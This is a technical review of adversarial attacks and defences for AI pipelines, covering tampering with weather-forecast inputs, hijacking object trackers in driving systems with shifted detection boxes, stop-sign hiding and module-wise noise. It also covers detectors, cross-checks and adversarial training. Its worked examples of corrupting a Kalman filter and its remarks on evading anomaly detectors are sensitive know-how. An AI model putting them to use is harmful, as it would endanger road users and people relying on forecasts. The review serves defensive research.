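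How much data an attacker can alter depends heavily on which source they can access. Satellites supply about 90% of the data that weather services assimilate, and a satellite in polar orbit covers almost the whole planet every 12 hours. The operator of such a satellite could alter data over a wide area, whereas someone with access to one ground station could alter very little.

The attacker also has to act before knowing the exact weather states to perturb. Imgrund and colleagues suggest calculating the perturbation from a forecast of those states, which would introduce further error. The calculation requires the model's weights. If the weights were secret, the attacker might have to learn from the model's responses, but a service that issues one forecast every 12 hours would take 500 days to answer 1,000 queries.

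Forecasts also go out of date quickly. A service that runs four times a day, as NOAA's version of GraphCast does, issues 38 newer forecasts, each starting from new observations, during the nine and a half days that Cyc-Attack's longer forecasts cover. If the attacker stops altering the data, a false storm may vanish from the next forecast, or a hidden one may return, before anyone has acted on the false forecast. The attacker would therefore have to continue until people made their decisions.

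Repeated tampering might become easier, however, because the short forecast used in assimilation comes from the previous state and can carry earlier false data forward. Imgrund and colleagues point out that an attacker might spread smaller changes over a longer period, but they tested only one attack at a time. None of these studies included a full cycle of false observations, assimilation and new forecasts, which would show whether the effects build up or fade.

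### The temperature sensor in Paris

The Paris case that Deng and colleagues cite as a precedent involved a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport in April 2026. Its readings rose suddenly by about 4°C on one day and 5°C on another, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Users of the betting website Polymarket had placed winning bets on the unexpected temperatures. One trader made thousands of dollars, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

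Technicians from Météo-France, the national weather service, examined the data and inspected the station. The service then filed a complaint alleging that someone had tampered with an automated data processing system. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the sensor supplied the daily temperatures for Paris. When these reports appeared in April, the police were still investigating and nobody had confirmed the cause.

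If the suspicion is correct, the case shows that someone may be able to reach a weather instrument and have a financial reason to do so. It is not evidence about the robustness of AI weather models. The bets depended on the recorded temperature, so anyone who altered it would not have needed to change a forecast, and the reports do not show that any forecast changed. The method would also have differed from the attack on GenCast, which relies on tiny coordinated changes all over the world, because the temperature at one station jumped by several degrees, enough for people to notice.

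## Object trackers and driving systems

A camera-based driving system is a cascade that makes new decisions many times a second. A detector finds the objects in each camera frame, and a tracker links the detections across frames into tracks. Later stages predict where each object will go, plan a path, and control the brakes and steering. The system also affects its own future input, because braking or turning changes what the camera records next.

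### Tracking by detection

Trackers in driving systems commonly use a design called tracking by detection. For each new frame, they carry out four steps:

1. The detector draws a box around each object and gives it a class, such as "car", and a confidence score.
2. A motion filter, usually a Kalman filter, uses each track's stored position and velocity to predict where its box should now be.
3. An association step matches the new boxes to the predicted ones. The usual measure of a match is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.
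4. The filter corrects each matched track. It moves the position part of the way from the prediction to the detected box, and adjusts the velocity.

The tracker reports a new object only after detecting it in H consecutive frames, and deletes a track after R frames without a match. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, cite recommended settings of H = 6 and R = 60 for a camera that takes 30 frames per second.

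These rules keep brief detection errors from creating or ending tracks. If the detector misses a car for ten frames, the filter keeps predicting the car's position and the track continues. A false detection that lasts five frames never becomes a track.

An attack that erases a tracked object only by hiding it from the detector would have to succeed in 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues express this as a success rate of at least 98%, because 59 successes out of 60 would not be enough. But the average rate matters less than the length of each unbroken run of successes. If each frame were independent, an attack with a 98.3% success rate would hide the object throughout a given 60-frame period only 36% of the time, and one with a 90% rate would do so 0.2% of the time. In practice, the detector's misses tend to cluster because consecutive frames look alike, so long runs are more common than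 this calculation suggests.

### How a shifted box corrupts the velocity

A box in the wrong place can do more damage than a missing box, because the filter uses it to update the velocity. A one-dimensional filter shows how. Let x be the stored position in pixels, v the velocity in pixels per frame, and z the position of the detected box. For each frame, the filter calculates:

prediction: p = x + v

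error: r = z − p

new position: x = p + 0.75r

new velocity: v = v + 0.5r

The two multipliers are fixed here for simplicity. A full Kalman filter calculates them from estimates of how noisy the detections and the motion are.

Suppose a parked car stays at position 0 in the image, its box is 100 pixels wide, and the tracker accepts a match if the IoU is at least 0.3. An attacker shifts the detected box by 40 pixels in frame 1 and hides it in frame 2. From frame 3 on, the detector works normally.

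| Frame | Detected box | Prediction | IoU | Stored position | Stored velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 (shifted) | 0 | 0.43 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | none (hidden) | 50 | – | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 70 | 0.18 | 70 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 90 | 0.05 | 90 | 20 |
| 8 | 0 | 170 | 0 | 170 | 20 |

In frame 3, the correct box is too far from the prediction to match, so the old track keeps moving at 20 pixels per frame even though the car is parked. The tracker treats the correct box as a possible new object and does not report it until frame 8, when it has appeared six times in a row. The false track can last until frame 61, about two seconds after the attack began.

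If the attacker had only hidden the box in both frames, the prediction would have stayed at 0 and the car would have matched again in frame 3. Shifting the box in frame 1 without hiding it in frame 2 would also have failed, because the correct box would have had an IoU of 0.33 with the prediction of 50, just enough to match. The filter would then have pulled the track back to 12.5.

### Tracker hijacking

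Jia and colleagues call this effect tracker hijacking, and theirs was the first study of adversarial attacks on detection and multiple-object tracking together. They drew 100 random clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of driving videos, and selected 20 that suited the test. They tried to make a parked vehicle appear to move into the road in ten clips and a vehicle ahead appear to leave the road in the other ten. The detector was YOLOv3, from a widely used family of fast detectors, and the tracker used a Kalman filter with IoU matching.

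On average, the attack had to alter two or three consecutive frames. With three altered frames it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while an attack that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time unless it lasted R frames. One altered frame was enough in 50% of cases when the filter's detection-noise setting was 0.1, and in 30% when it was 0.01. The lower setting gives detections more weight, so extra weight does not necessarily make hijacking easier.

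Making parked vehicles appear to enter the road took fewer frames. They seem to move backwards relative to the car carrying the camera, so a false velocity towards the road differs more from their original velocity.

A false track can last for up to R frames, or two seconds, which is long enough to cause unnecessary braking. A real vehicle that loses its track is missing for only about H frames, or 0.2 seconds, during which a car travelling at 30 mph covers 2.7 metres. An attack counted as successful if the real box no longer matched any existing track when the attack stopped. The experiments used altered recorded video, with no planner or brakes, so they do not show how often either effect would cause a crash.

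### Matching by appearance

Some trackers also compare the appearance of objects. A neural network turns the image inside each box into a list of numbers, called an appearance feature, and the association step favours pairs with similar features. This can help when a false box contains only road, because its feature should not resemble the car's. One later attack, which surrounded an object with false boxes, was ineffective against advanced trackers that used appearance features, according to Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*.

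But the features come from a neural network, so an attacker can also target them. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) disrupted the identities that trackers assigned to pedestrians whose paths crossed, exploiting both the appearance network and the association step. The attack had to alter the whole video frame, which is harder than placing an object in the scene.

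In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared trackers with and without appearance features in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They paired four trackers with two detectors and perturbed 300 consecutive frames on each of seven maps, using an attack that made the detector report many false objects. One of their measures, HOTA, is the geometric mean of detection accuracy and association accuracy, so a tracker scores well only if it does well on both.

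With YOLOv3, the attack reduced HOTA from 53–56% to 15–17% across the trackers tested. With YOLOv4, HOTA fell to 25–27%. Under attack, HOTA therefore differed by about ten percentage points between detectors but only about two between trackers. Even a sophisticated association step can do little to correct false boxes that persist for hundreds of frames.

Another of their measures is multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

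MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false objects + identity switches) / true objects

Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) fell as low as −773%. Each real object can add at most one miss or identity switch per frame, so there must have been at least 7.7 false boxes for every real object.

### Trackers that learn detection and tracking together

Newer trackers combine detection and association in one neural network. They represent each tracked object by a query, a list of numbers describing its appearance and motion, and carry the query from frame to frame. This removes the Kalman filter and the fixed matching rule but adds a learned memory and, in many designs, a limit on the number of queries.

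In *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues tested two new attacks on five of these trackers. One fills the available queries with false objects, and the other disrupts the memory that links each object to its past. The table gives HOTA scores for three of the trackers on MOT20, a set of videos of dense crowds. Lower scores mean a more successful attack.

| Tracker | No attack | Older attack: flood of false boxes | Older attack: hijacking | New attack: fill the queries | New attack: disrupt the memory |
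|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTRv2 | 59.6 | 29.3 | 58.3 | 29.6 | 56.7 |
| MeMOTR | 69.6 | 62.5 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 37.7 |
| CO-MOT | 64.3 | 33.5 | 57.7 | 33.4 | 49.3 |

Hijacking barely affected MOTRv2, which has no Kalman filter for the attack to exploit. But it lowered MeMOTR's score by 12 points, so removing the filter did not give complete protection. Flooding MOTRv2 and CO-MOT with false boxes worked about as well as the new attacks, so the figures do not fully support Bouzidi and colleagues' conclusion that attacks designed for older trackers are ineffective against newer ones. The clearest advantage of a new attack in the table is against MeMOTR, which has a long-term memory.

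In one example, altering a single frame made MeMOTR drop every track, and it did not start new ones until 15 frames later, although the frames in between were normal. Jia and colleagues' results show that tracking by detection can also carry an error forward for dozens of frames, through the velocity stored in a Kalman filter. This weakens the contrast that Bouzidi and colleagues draw between MeMOTR and tracking by detection, which they describe as resetting itself because it matches each frame separately.

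The study also simulated interference with the camera. The resulting motion blur lowered the HOTA of MOTR, an earlier tracker of this type, from 55.1 to 36.2 on MOT20. MOTRv2 and CO-MOT lost only about five to seven points, perhaps because their stronger detectors filtered out some of the blur.

### Confusing a tracker without fooling the detector

The attacks described so far change the detector's output, but Wang, Man and colleagues showed that a tracker can confuse two people or vehicles even when every box is correct. A typical Kalman filter assumes constant velocity between frames, so someone who suddenly speeds up or slows down is not where the filter predicts. If another person is close to the predicted position, the association step may give that person the first person's identity.

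In the CARLA simulator, optimised movements transferred an identity in 100% of tests against SORT, a simple tracker with a Kalman filter and IoU matching. The same movements succeeded up to 93% of the time against five other trackers. Simpler movements that a person could perform succeeded in up to 45% of real-world trials.

In a driving system, a tracker that confuses two vehicles would attach one vehicle's history to the other. The prediction stage could then wrongly predict that a car travelling parallel to the system's own car will turn towards it, or that an approaching car will stay in its lane. Testing the detector would not reveal the error, because it arises entirely downstream.

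### Why hiding a stop sign often failed

A changed track matters only if it also changes the car's behaviour. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors would make a car run them. The researchers printed altered signs, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often four detectors found them in each distance range. They then removed detections in a driving simulator to match those rates. The simulated system had a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software, and standard controllers for speed and steering.

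The five combinations of attack and detector had an average success rate of about 45%, and the best reached 71.2%. Yet none made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph in conditions where it stopped reliably for a normal sign. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. One attack on YOLOv3 hid the sign well at long range, but the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames at 15–20 metres, so the system was tracking the sign before the car had to brake.

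The attack also had a smaller effect than the 71.2% figure suggests. That figure is the average miss rate over nine distance ranges, and YOLOv2, the detector in that test, could not detect even a normal sign beyond 20 metres. The average miss rate for the normal sign was 66.4%, so the attack added less than five percentage points.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances that affect braking. They also accounted for how long the sign appears at each size as the car approaches. The table shows the change for each detector, with ten simulated runs at each speed. A dash means they did not report a result.

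| Detector | Missed detections, all distances | Missed detections, critical distances | Runs past the line, 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% → 100% | – | – |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% → 40% | 0% → 100% | – |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 100% |

The 10% figure required a further adjustment to the attack. An intermediate design for YOLOv2 raised the overall miss rate only from 71.2% to 74.2%, but the share of runs past the line rose from 0% to 90%. The overall average does not show the much larger increase at 15–20 metres, where the miss rate rose from 65% to 99%.

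The original result also depends on the car's settings. At 35 mph, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop, but one that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs about 36 metres and so has to detect the sign from further away. The original attack on YOLOv5 caused no violations with the harder braking, but with the gentler braking it caused violations in 20% of runs with one set of tracker thresholds and 50% with another.

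The result also does not apply to every object. An existing T-shirt pattern designed to hide pedestrians led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, even though it had not been redesigned for the whole system.

The simulator removed detections at random within each distance range. Real misses are more likely to occur in consecutive frames, which would cause tracks to be deleted more often at the same average miss rate. The test may therefore have underestimated the effect of the original attacks.

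### When later stages overrule a model

Some driving systems use a neural network to choose waypoints, the positions the car should pass through. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three published driving systems in the CARLA simulator without modifying them. They placed printed patterns in the scene, some designed to stop the car and others to steer it off course.

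The stopping patterns worked against all three systems, but the steering patterns initially failed. In two systems, TCP and NEAT, the steering patterns changed the direction of the network's waypoints but not the final steering command. Both systems have a rule that steers the car toward the next GPS target if the waypoints point too far away from it. When Wong and colleagues disabled this rule in TCP, the car left its lane. Disabling it in NEAT was not enough, probably because the controller that converts waypoints into steering commands also reduced the effect.

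The GPS rule works because its information does not come from the camera. It checks direction but not whether the car should be moving, which may be why it did not prevent the stopping attack. Earlier research found that such rules can also cause mistakes in normal driving. The attacks took place at two locations in one simulated town, so they show that overruling can happen but not how often it would happen elsewhere.

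The success of an attack on a system without such a check can depend heavily on which module it targets. *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping* found that perturbations aimed at the steering predictor quickly caused failures, while those aimed at the lane-detection module had to be much larger to cause them. Random noise of the same size as the steering perturbations had a negligible effect.

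### Noise between driving modules

Engineers can also train a driving system's separate tracking, mapping, prediction and planning modules together. UniAD is a well-known example. Its modules exchange lists of learned features instead of boxes and tracks, so there are no simple rules between them to filter out small changes in a module's output.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, added optimised noise to UniAD's camera images and to the features at four points between its modules. They compared this attack with two that alter only the images. Recall is the share of real objects that the tracker finds, and planning error is the average distance between the planned path and the path a human driver took.

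| Where the noise enters | Tracking recall | Planning error | Planned paths that hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.449 | 1.09 m | 0.32% |
| Images, one pattern for all | 0.095 | 1.31 m | 0.45% |
| Images, a new pattern for each | 0.051 | 2.90 m | 2.27% |
| Images and four points between modules | 0.051 | 5.37 m | 4.33% |

The single image pattern reduced tracking recall by almost 80% but changed the planned path relatively little. Tracking recall was therefore a poor predictor of planning error. The last two rows also show this, since they have the same recall but very different planning errors.

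Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the severe planning errors to the accumulation of errors through the modules. This is probably part of the explanation, but their method also adds noise directly to the features that describe the car's own intentions, just before the planner. Some of the extra error may therefore have passed through few modules. To add this noise, an attacker would also need access to the internals of the running system, which altering a camera image does not require.

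Adding noise to one module at a time separates these explanations better. *RobustE2E* (2024) reports that noise in a single module harmed every later task and that the planner recovered little. It identifies perception as a primary target for noise. In its simulated and real-world driving tests, errors also accumulated across the system's components.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The UniAD results come from an open-loop test, in which the system plans a path for recorded data but does not drive. If it plans a left turn, the next image still shows the view from the path the car took during recording. In a closed-loop test, the system's decision moves the car and so determines its next input. A small steering error can then grow as the car reaches positions unlike those in its training data, or the system can correct the error in the next frame.

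*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published scores for eight driving systems on an open-loop and a closed-loop benchmark. The overall rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. The open-loop collision score alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop success. An open-loop test may therefore identify the better driving systems but be much less useful for identifying which ones avoid collisions. Both correlations are uncertain because they are based on only eight systems.

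Closed-loop tests need a baseline because two runs of an unaltered system can differ. *ReasonBreak* (2026) subtracts the deviation in a normal run from the deviation under attack, then requires the average difference over a window of consecutive steps to exceed a threshold. An average over the whole drive could hide a serious failure near the end, and a single step could reflect a momentary disturbance.

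Collisions may be too rare to distinguish between systems. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested each perception method three times on each of 155 routes. The new method had two preventable collisions in 465 runs, and the worst alternative had eight. Even this difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.11 if the runs are independent). The study therefore also counted missed and unnecessary braking. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) similarly recorded both collisions and the smallest distance to another vehicle in 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights.

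### When component tests overstate or understate the risk

A component test overstates the risk when it counts errors that the rest of the system would ignore or correct, such as a missed sign too far away to affect braking or a false object of an irrelevant class. When Wu, Chan and colleagues applied the same perturbation to every frame, most of YOLOv3's false objects were birds and most of YOLOv4's were chairs. A driving system that tracks only vehicles would often discard these objects, so the tracking scores exaggerate the effect on its decisions.

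Testing a component on its own understates the risk when later stages enlarge an error that the test accepts. Many detection tests count a box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. In the earlier filter example, a shift of 30 pixels gives an IoU of 0.54, so this test would record no error. The filter would still store a false velocity of 15 pixels per frame. If the detector then missed the car in the next two frames, the prediction would be 67.5 pixels off when the detector found the car again, too far away to match the correct box.

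The prediction stage can amplify small shifts in the same way. If a car's measured position drifts sideways by 0.5 metres over half a second, its apparent sideways speed is 1 m/s. At that speed, its predicted position three seconds later is another 3 metres to the side, which is enough to put it in the next lane.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested position errors of this size in a closed loop. Its simulated car combined its own laser scans with attacker-controlled data from another vehicle. The attack could shift an object's position by at most 0.5 metres, but it caused unnecessary braking on nine of 12 clear roads. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for this rate is wide, from about 43% to 95%. In those nine cases, the error still affected braking after passing through the car's full chain of perception, tracking, prediction and speed control.

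### Scoring perception by its effect on the plan

Testing every detector in a closed loop takes a lot of resources, and a standard accuracy score treats a falsely detected car behind the vehicle much like one directly ahead. As a middle option, *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) proposes running the same planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then measuring how much the planned path changes.

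Their planner gives a probability for each position the car might occupy at several future times. Let P be these probabilities at one future time when the planner receives the true objects, and Q the probabilities when it receives the detected ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far Q is from P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum covers every position x. The metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), adds this divergence over all future times. It is zero if the detections are perfect, and higher values are worse.

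For example, suppose there is one future time and two possible positions, one if the car continues and one if it stops. Given the true objects, the planner assigns continuing a probability of 0.90 and stopping a probability of 0.10.

| Detection error | Continue | Stop | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Misses a parked car far behind | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Adds a false car directly ahead | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.76 |

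Each detector makes one mistake, but the false car ahead scores almost 900 times worse.

Philion and colleagues applied the metric to a leading detector on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. In the worst case, the detector placed a false object just in front of the car, which made the truck ahead appear to be moving backwards. The planner then predicted that the car would stop instead of continuing. In the best case, the detector reported several people who were not there, but the car was waiting at a traffic light and the plan hardly changed.

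They also showed people pairs of detection errors on which PKL and the standard nuScenes score disagreed, and asked which error was more dangerous. People agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. Because the pairs included only disagreements, this does not mean that PKL is right 79% of the time in general. Some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task.

PKL assumes that other road users do not react to the car during the planning period, so it cannot show how an error develops in a closed loop. Its planner also uses the detections from the previous two seconds without the tracker that a real system might have. PKL may therefore penalise a brief error that a tracker would remove, or miss a false velocity that a tracker would store.

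The score also depends on the planner. If a planner barely responds to pedestrians, a detector that misses one will still get nearly the same score. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore recommends checking the planner thoroughly first and comparing only scores from the same planner.

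## Detecting manipulation and making cascades harder to mislead

A defender can check the data entering a cascade, compare its stages with one another, or make the stages less sensitive to small changes. If someone edits GraphCast's forecast directly, checking the input won't detect the edit, because the input is still genuine. But GraphCast is deterministic, so rerunning it from a trusted copy of the input would reproduce the original forecast, apart from rounding, and reveal the edit. This doesn't work for an upstream attack, because the altered input produces the altered forecast, so the defender has to find signs of tampering in the input itself.

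### Comparing an input with past weather

Deng and colleagues built a detector using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of maps. They fitted it to unaltered inputs from TC1, their larger set of storms, excluding any within seven days of a storm in TC2, the set they attacked. For each variable, they kept enough patterns to explain 95% of the variance. The detector rebuilds a new map from these patterns, measures the part it cannot reproduce, and divides that error by its usual size. The anomaly score is the average of these scaled errors over 11 variables.

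Unaltered TC2 inputs had an average score of 0.825, compared with 1.120 for Cyc-Attack's inputs and about 165 for those of ALA, the rival attack. The detector caught every ALA input. Cyc-Attack smooths its changes and keeps them near the storm tracks, so averaging over a whole map dilutes them.

Deng and colleagues then gave more weight to the variables whose scores Cyc-Attack had raised most. For each storm, they learned the weights from attacks on the other nine. The thresholds below are percentiles of the scores of unaltered TC1 inputs, so the 95% threshold should give false alarms on about 5% of similar inputs.

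| Detector | 95% threshold | 98% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Weights learned from Cyc-Attack | 80% | 70% | 0% |

The 80% figure represents eight of only ten storms, and its exact 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. The altered inputs used for training and testing came from the same attack, so the improvement shows only that the detector can recognise an attack it has already seen. Nobody adapted the attack to the new detector, although this would be easy to try because the score is a weighted sum of squared errors and its gradient is simple to compute.

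The reweighted detector raised no false alarms on the ten unaltered inputs, but a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would also raise none about 60% of the time. At that rate, a service that runs four forecasts a day would get a false alarm every five days on average. The 99% threshold would reduce this to one every 25 days, but neither version of the detector caught anything at that threshold. With at most 285 unaltered inputs, that threshold depends on roughly the three most unusual ones, so a single odd but genuine weather state could raise it considerably.

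### Looking for extra noise

Imgrund and colleagues tested a different kind of detector against their attack on GenCast. The estimated state of the atmosphere always contains some error, which they treated as random noise with variance σ². An independent perturbation with variance ε² raises the total variance to σ² + ε². The detector, a chi-square test for variance, checks whether the measured variance exceeds σ² by more than chance would explain. They assumed that σ² is constant and that the defender knows it exactly, although no weather service has such precise knowledge.

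Each attack used the smallest perturbation that produced an extreme forecast. The test detected 3.07% of the wind attacks, 2.96% of the temperature attacks and 0.20% of the rain attacks. Two older attacks need much more noise to reach the same thresholds, so the test detected them over 95% of the time, except for one attack on temperature (46%).

Sampling error makes manipulation hard to detect from the variance. The measured variance of N independent values typically differs from the true variance by a fraction √(2/N), which is 0.55% for one map of 65,160 grid points. On average, a 0.08% increase in noise was enough to produce extreme wind. This raises the variance by 0.16%, less than a third of the typical sampling error. If the 0.08% is instead the ratio of the perturbation's standard deviation to the background error's, the variance rises by less than one part in a million.

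The perturbation budgets explain much of the difference between the studies. Suppose, for illustration, a temperature has a standard deviation of 10°C and a background error of 1°C. Cyc-Attack's input budget would allow a change of 30°C at any point. The GenCast budget would allow a typical change of 0.0025°C, or 0.07°C on the looser reading. The PCA detector would probably miss such small changes, since ordinary weather varies far more.

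The detectors also differ in strictness. A variance test should flag data with added noise at least as often as clean data, so a detection rate of 0.20% implies a false alarm rate of at most 0.20%. Deng and colleagues' strictest threshold allowed a false alarm rate of about 1% and still detected nothing.

Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence. Their result supports this for tests of the total amount of noise, but a defender could also look for a pattern. Suppose the defender knows the direction of the perturbation across ten million values. Under their assumptions, natural noise along that direction has a standard deviation of one background error, while a perturbation at the full 0.25% budget adds 0.0025 × √10,000,000, or about 7.9 background errors, which would be obvious. A perturbation at 0.08% adds only about 2.5, which would be much less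 clear.

A real defender doesn't know the direction, but can use the same weather model as the attacker to calculate likely directions. Checking many possible targets would increase false alarms, and real errors are not independent from point to point. Neither study tested such a detector, so the general conclusion is too strong. Still, a useful detector will probably need a good deal of information about the attack.

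### Cross-checks with a physical model

A defender can also compare the forecast with one from a physics-based weather model. Imgrund and colleagues consider doing this whenever the AI model predicts an extreme event, which would preserve most of the savings in computing time. This would trigger a second forecast if an attacker invented a hurricane, but not if the attacker hid a real one, because the altered forecast would show no extreme event. In the Cyclone Amphan example, the altered forecast for the target region was dry.

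Running both the AI and physical models every time would close this gap, but someone would then have to interpret their disagreements. A disagreement does not prove tampering, because AI models can predict extreme events earlier and more accurately than physical ones. Disagreements would also be common, because the tracker misses many real storms even in unaltered AI forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues argue that running both models is not an adequate long-term defence, but they did not measure how many attacks it would expose.

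The two forecasts are not fully independent if they start from the same altered weather state. A tiny perturbation designed for GenCast would probably act like random noise in a physical model, but a large change near a storm could mislead both models. Starting the second forecast only from trusted observations would make the two more independent, although the second forecast may be less accurate because it uses less data.

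### Consistency between variables, times and models

Imgrund and colleagues argue that weather services' existing consistency and range checks cannot catch their attack, because its changes are smaller than ordinary errors.

Such checks may work better against Cyc-Attack. In unaltered TC1 data, the geopotential at 300 hPa never exceeded 96,788 m²/s², but the altered inputs reached 104,380, which puts that pressure level about 770 metres higher. A limit on individual values would reject such an input even if the PCA detector's averaging hid the extreme value, but an attacker who knew the limit could stay below it.

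Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, measured the benefit of checking models against one another. They trained 25 image classifiers, one for each of 18 primates and seven broader groups. A downstream stage combined the classifiers' outputs using rules such as "a gorilla is a great ape" and "nothing is both a monkey and a lemur". An attacker who makes one classifier report a siamang, a small ape, must also overcome the other classifiers' evidence that the animal is a great ape.

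The table gives the certified share, meaning the share of cases in which the correct answer provably survives every perturbation of the stated size.

| Perturbation size | Classifiers attacked | Certified with rules | Certified without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 60% | 52% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 76% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 34% | 20% |

Accuracy on normal images was slightly higher with the rules (96.1%) than without them (95.5%). The figures without rules barely change as the attacker reaches more classifiers, so they seem to include only classifiers under attack. Much of the rules' advantage at 10% therefore comes from classifiers that weren't attacked. The rules also can't distinguish a gorilla from a chimpanzee, since both are great apes.

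Yang and colleagues also tested a system that extracted share prices from news articles, with a rule that the prices on successive days had to match the reported change. When an attacker could lower every extractor's confidence by 0.5, the certified share was 100% with the rules and 94.7% without them. The 94.7% is higher than the 91.3% accuracy reported without any attack, so these two figures cannot describe the same test.

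In a weather cascade, an attacker who edits the forecast directly has to keep wind, pressure and temperature physically consistent, and each state consistent with the one before. An attacker who intervenes before GraphCast runs has less to do, because GraphCast computes the whole forecast and will usually keep it consistent.

### Ensembles and graded outputs

An ensemble of forecasts does not help if all its members make the same error. The attack on GenCast succeeded against the median of five forecasts because all five started from the same altered weather state and the perturbation worked across different samples of random noise.

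Using different models may help more. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested whether attacks transfer between UniAD and another driving system, VAD. Noise designed for UniAD raised VAD's planning error only from 0.73 to 0.76 metres, but noise designed for VAD raised UniAD's error from 1.08 to 2.12 metres. Comparing the two systems' plans could reveal such an attack, but would not show which plan to follow.

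Graded outputs can also reveal when a small change has pushed a detection just below the threshold. In the earlier example, lowering one wind value by 0.2 m/s deleted a storm because the tracker outputs only yes or no. If it also reported near misses, a forecaster would still see a candidate with nine of the ten required wind steps.

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compares two similar models that predict the movement of other road users. Trajectron++ receives one label for each object, such as "car", while HAICU receives a probability for each possible label. With the same planner and an eight-second horizon, the closed-loop driving score was 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++.

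This is only indirect evidence for passing probabilities downstream. HAICU learned from such probabilities in its training data, but the test data did not contain any. Trajectron++ was also a weak comparison, since simply assuming that every vehicle keeps its current velocity gave a score of 0.72. The test did not include an attacker, and a graded output can help an attacker by providing a gradient to follow.

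An attacker can also target the uncertainty that an upstream model reports. When Shah and colleagues multiplied HAICU's predicted variances by five before the planner used them, the driving score fell from 0.73 to 0.64. In *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, Xu, Park and colleagues (2026) use uncertainty to construct safe regions in which their planner can always find a path, and they test the method on small wheeled robots. The method's safety still depends on the uncertainty estimates, which an attacker could try to make too small.

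### Training on perturbed data

Engineers can also train a downstream stage to tolerate imperfect upstream outputs by including them in its training data. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that predict a vehicle's path from its past positions. They added random noise to the vehicle's past steering and acceleration, which kept the altered path drivable. At prediction time, they averaged the results for 20 noisy copies, and in some tests they also trained the model on noisy paths.

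The table gives the average position error at German roundabouts, in metres. The attack could move the vehicle's past positions by up to 0.25 metres.

| Model | Defence | Normal data | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | None | 0.116 | 4.989 |
| | Averaging only | 0.533 | 2.822 |
| | Averaging and training | 0.376 | 0.487 |
| ADAPT | None | 0.537 | 0.655 |
| | Averaging only | 0.494 | 0.541 |
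| | Averaging and training | 0.647 | 0.669 |

Training removed most of the attack's effect on Trajectron++ but more than tripled its error on normal data. ADAPT was already fairly robust, and training made it perform worse both under attack and on normal data. Using four times as much noise without extra training raised Trajectron++'s error under attack to 10.6 metres, twice the error with no defence.

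Nobody can train TempestExtremes this way because its rules are fixed, but engineers could adjust its thresholds or replace it with a learned tracker. Retraining a weather model on attacks would be much more expensive, and Imgrund and colleagues think the cost is probably prohibitive.

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* adds noise at five connections between modules in UniAD, a driving system whose modules train together. At each training step, the method finds noise that increases the combined loss of all modules, then trains the system to perform well despite it. It also adjusts the weight of each module's loss so that no module falls behind the others. Noise on the link from tracking to motion prediction contributed most to robustness.

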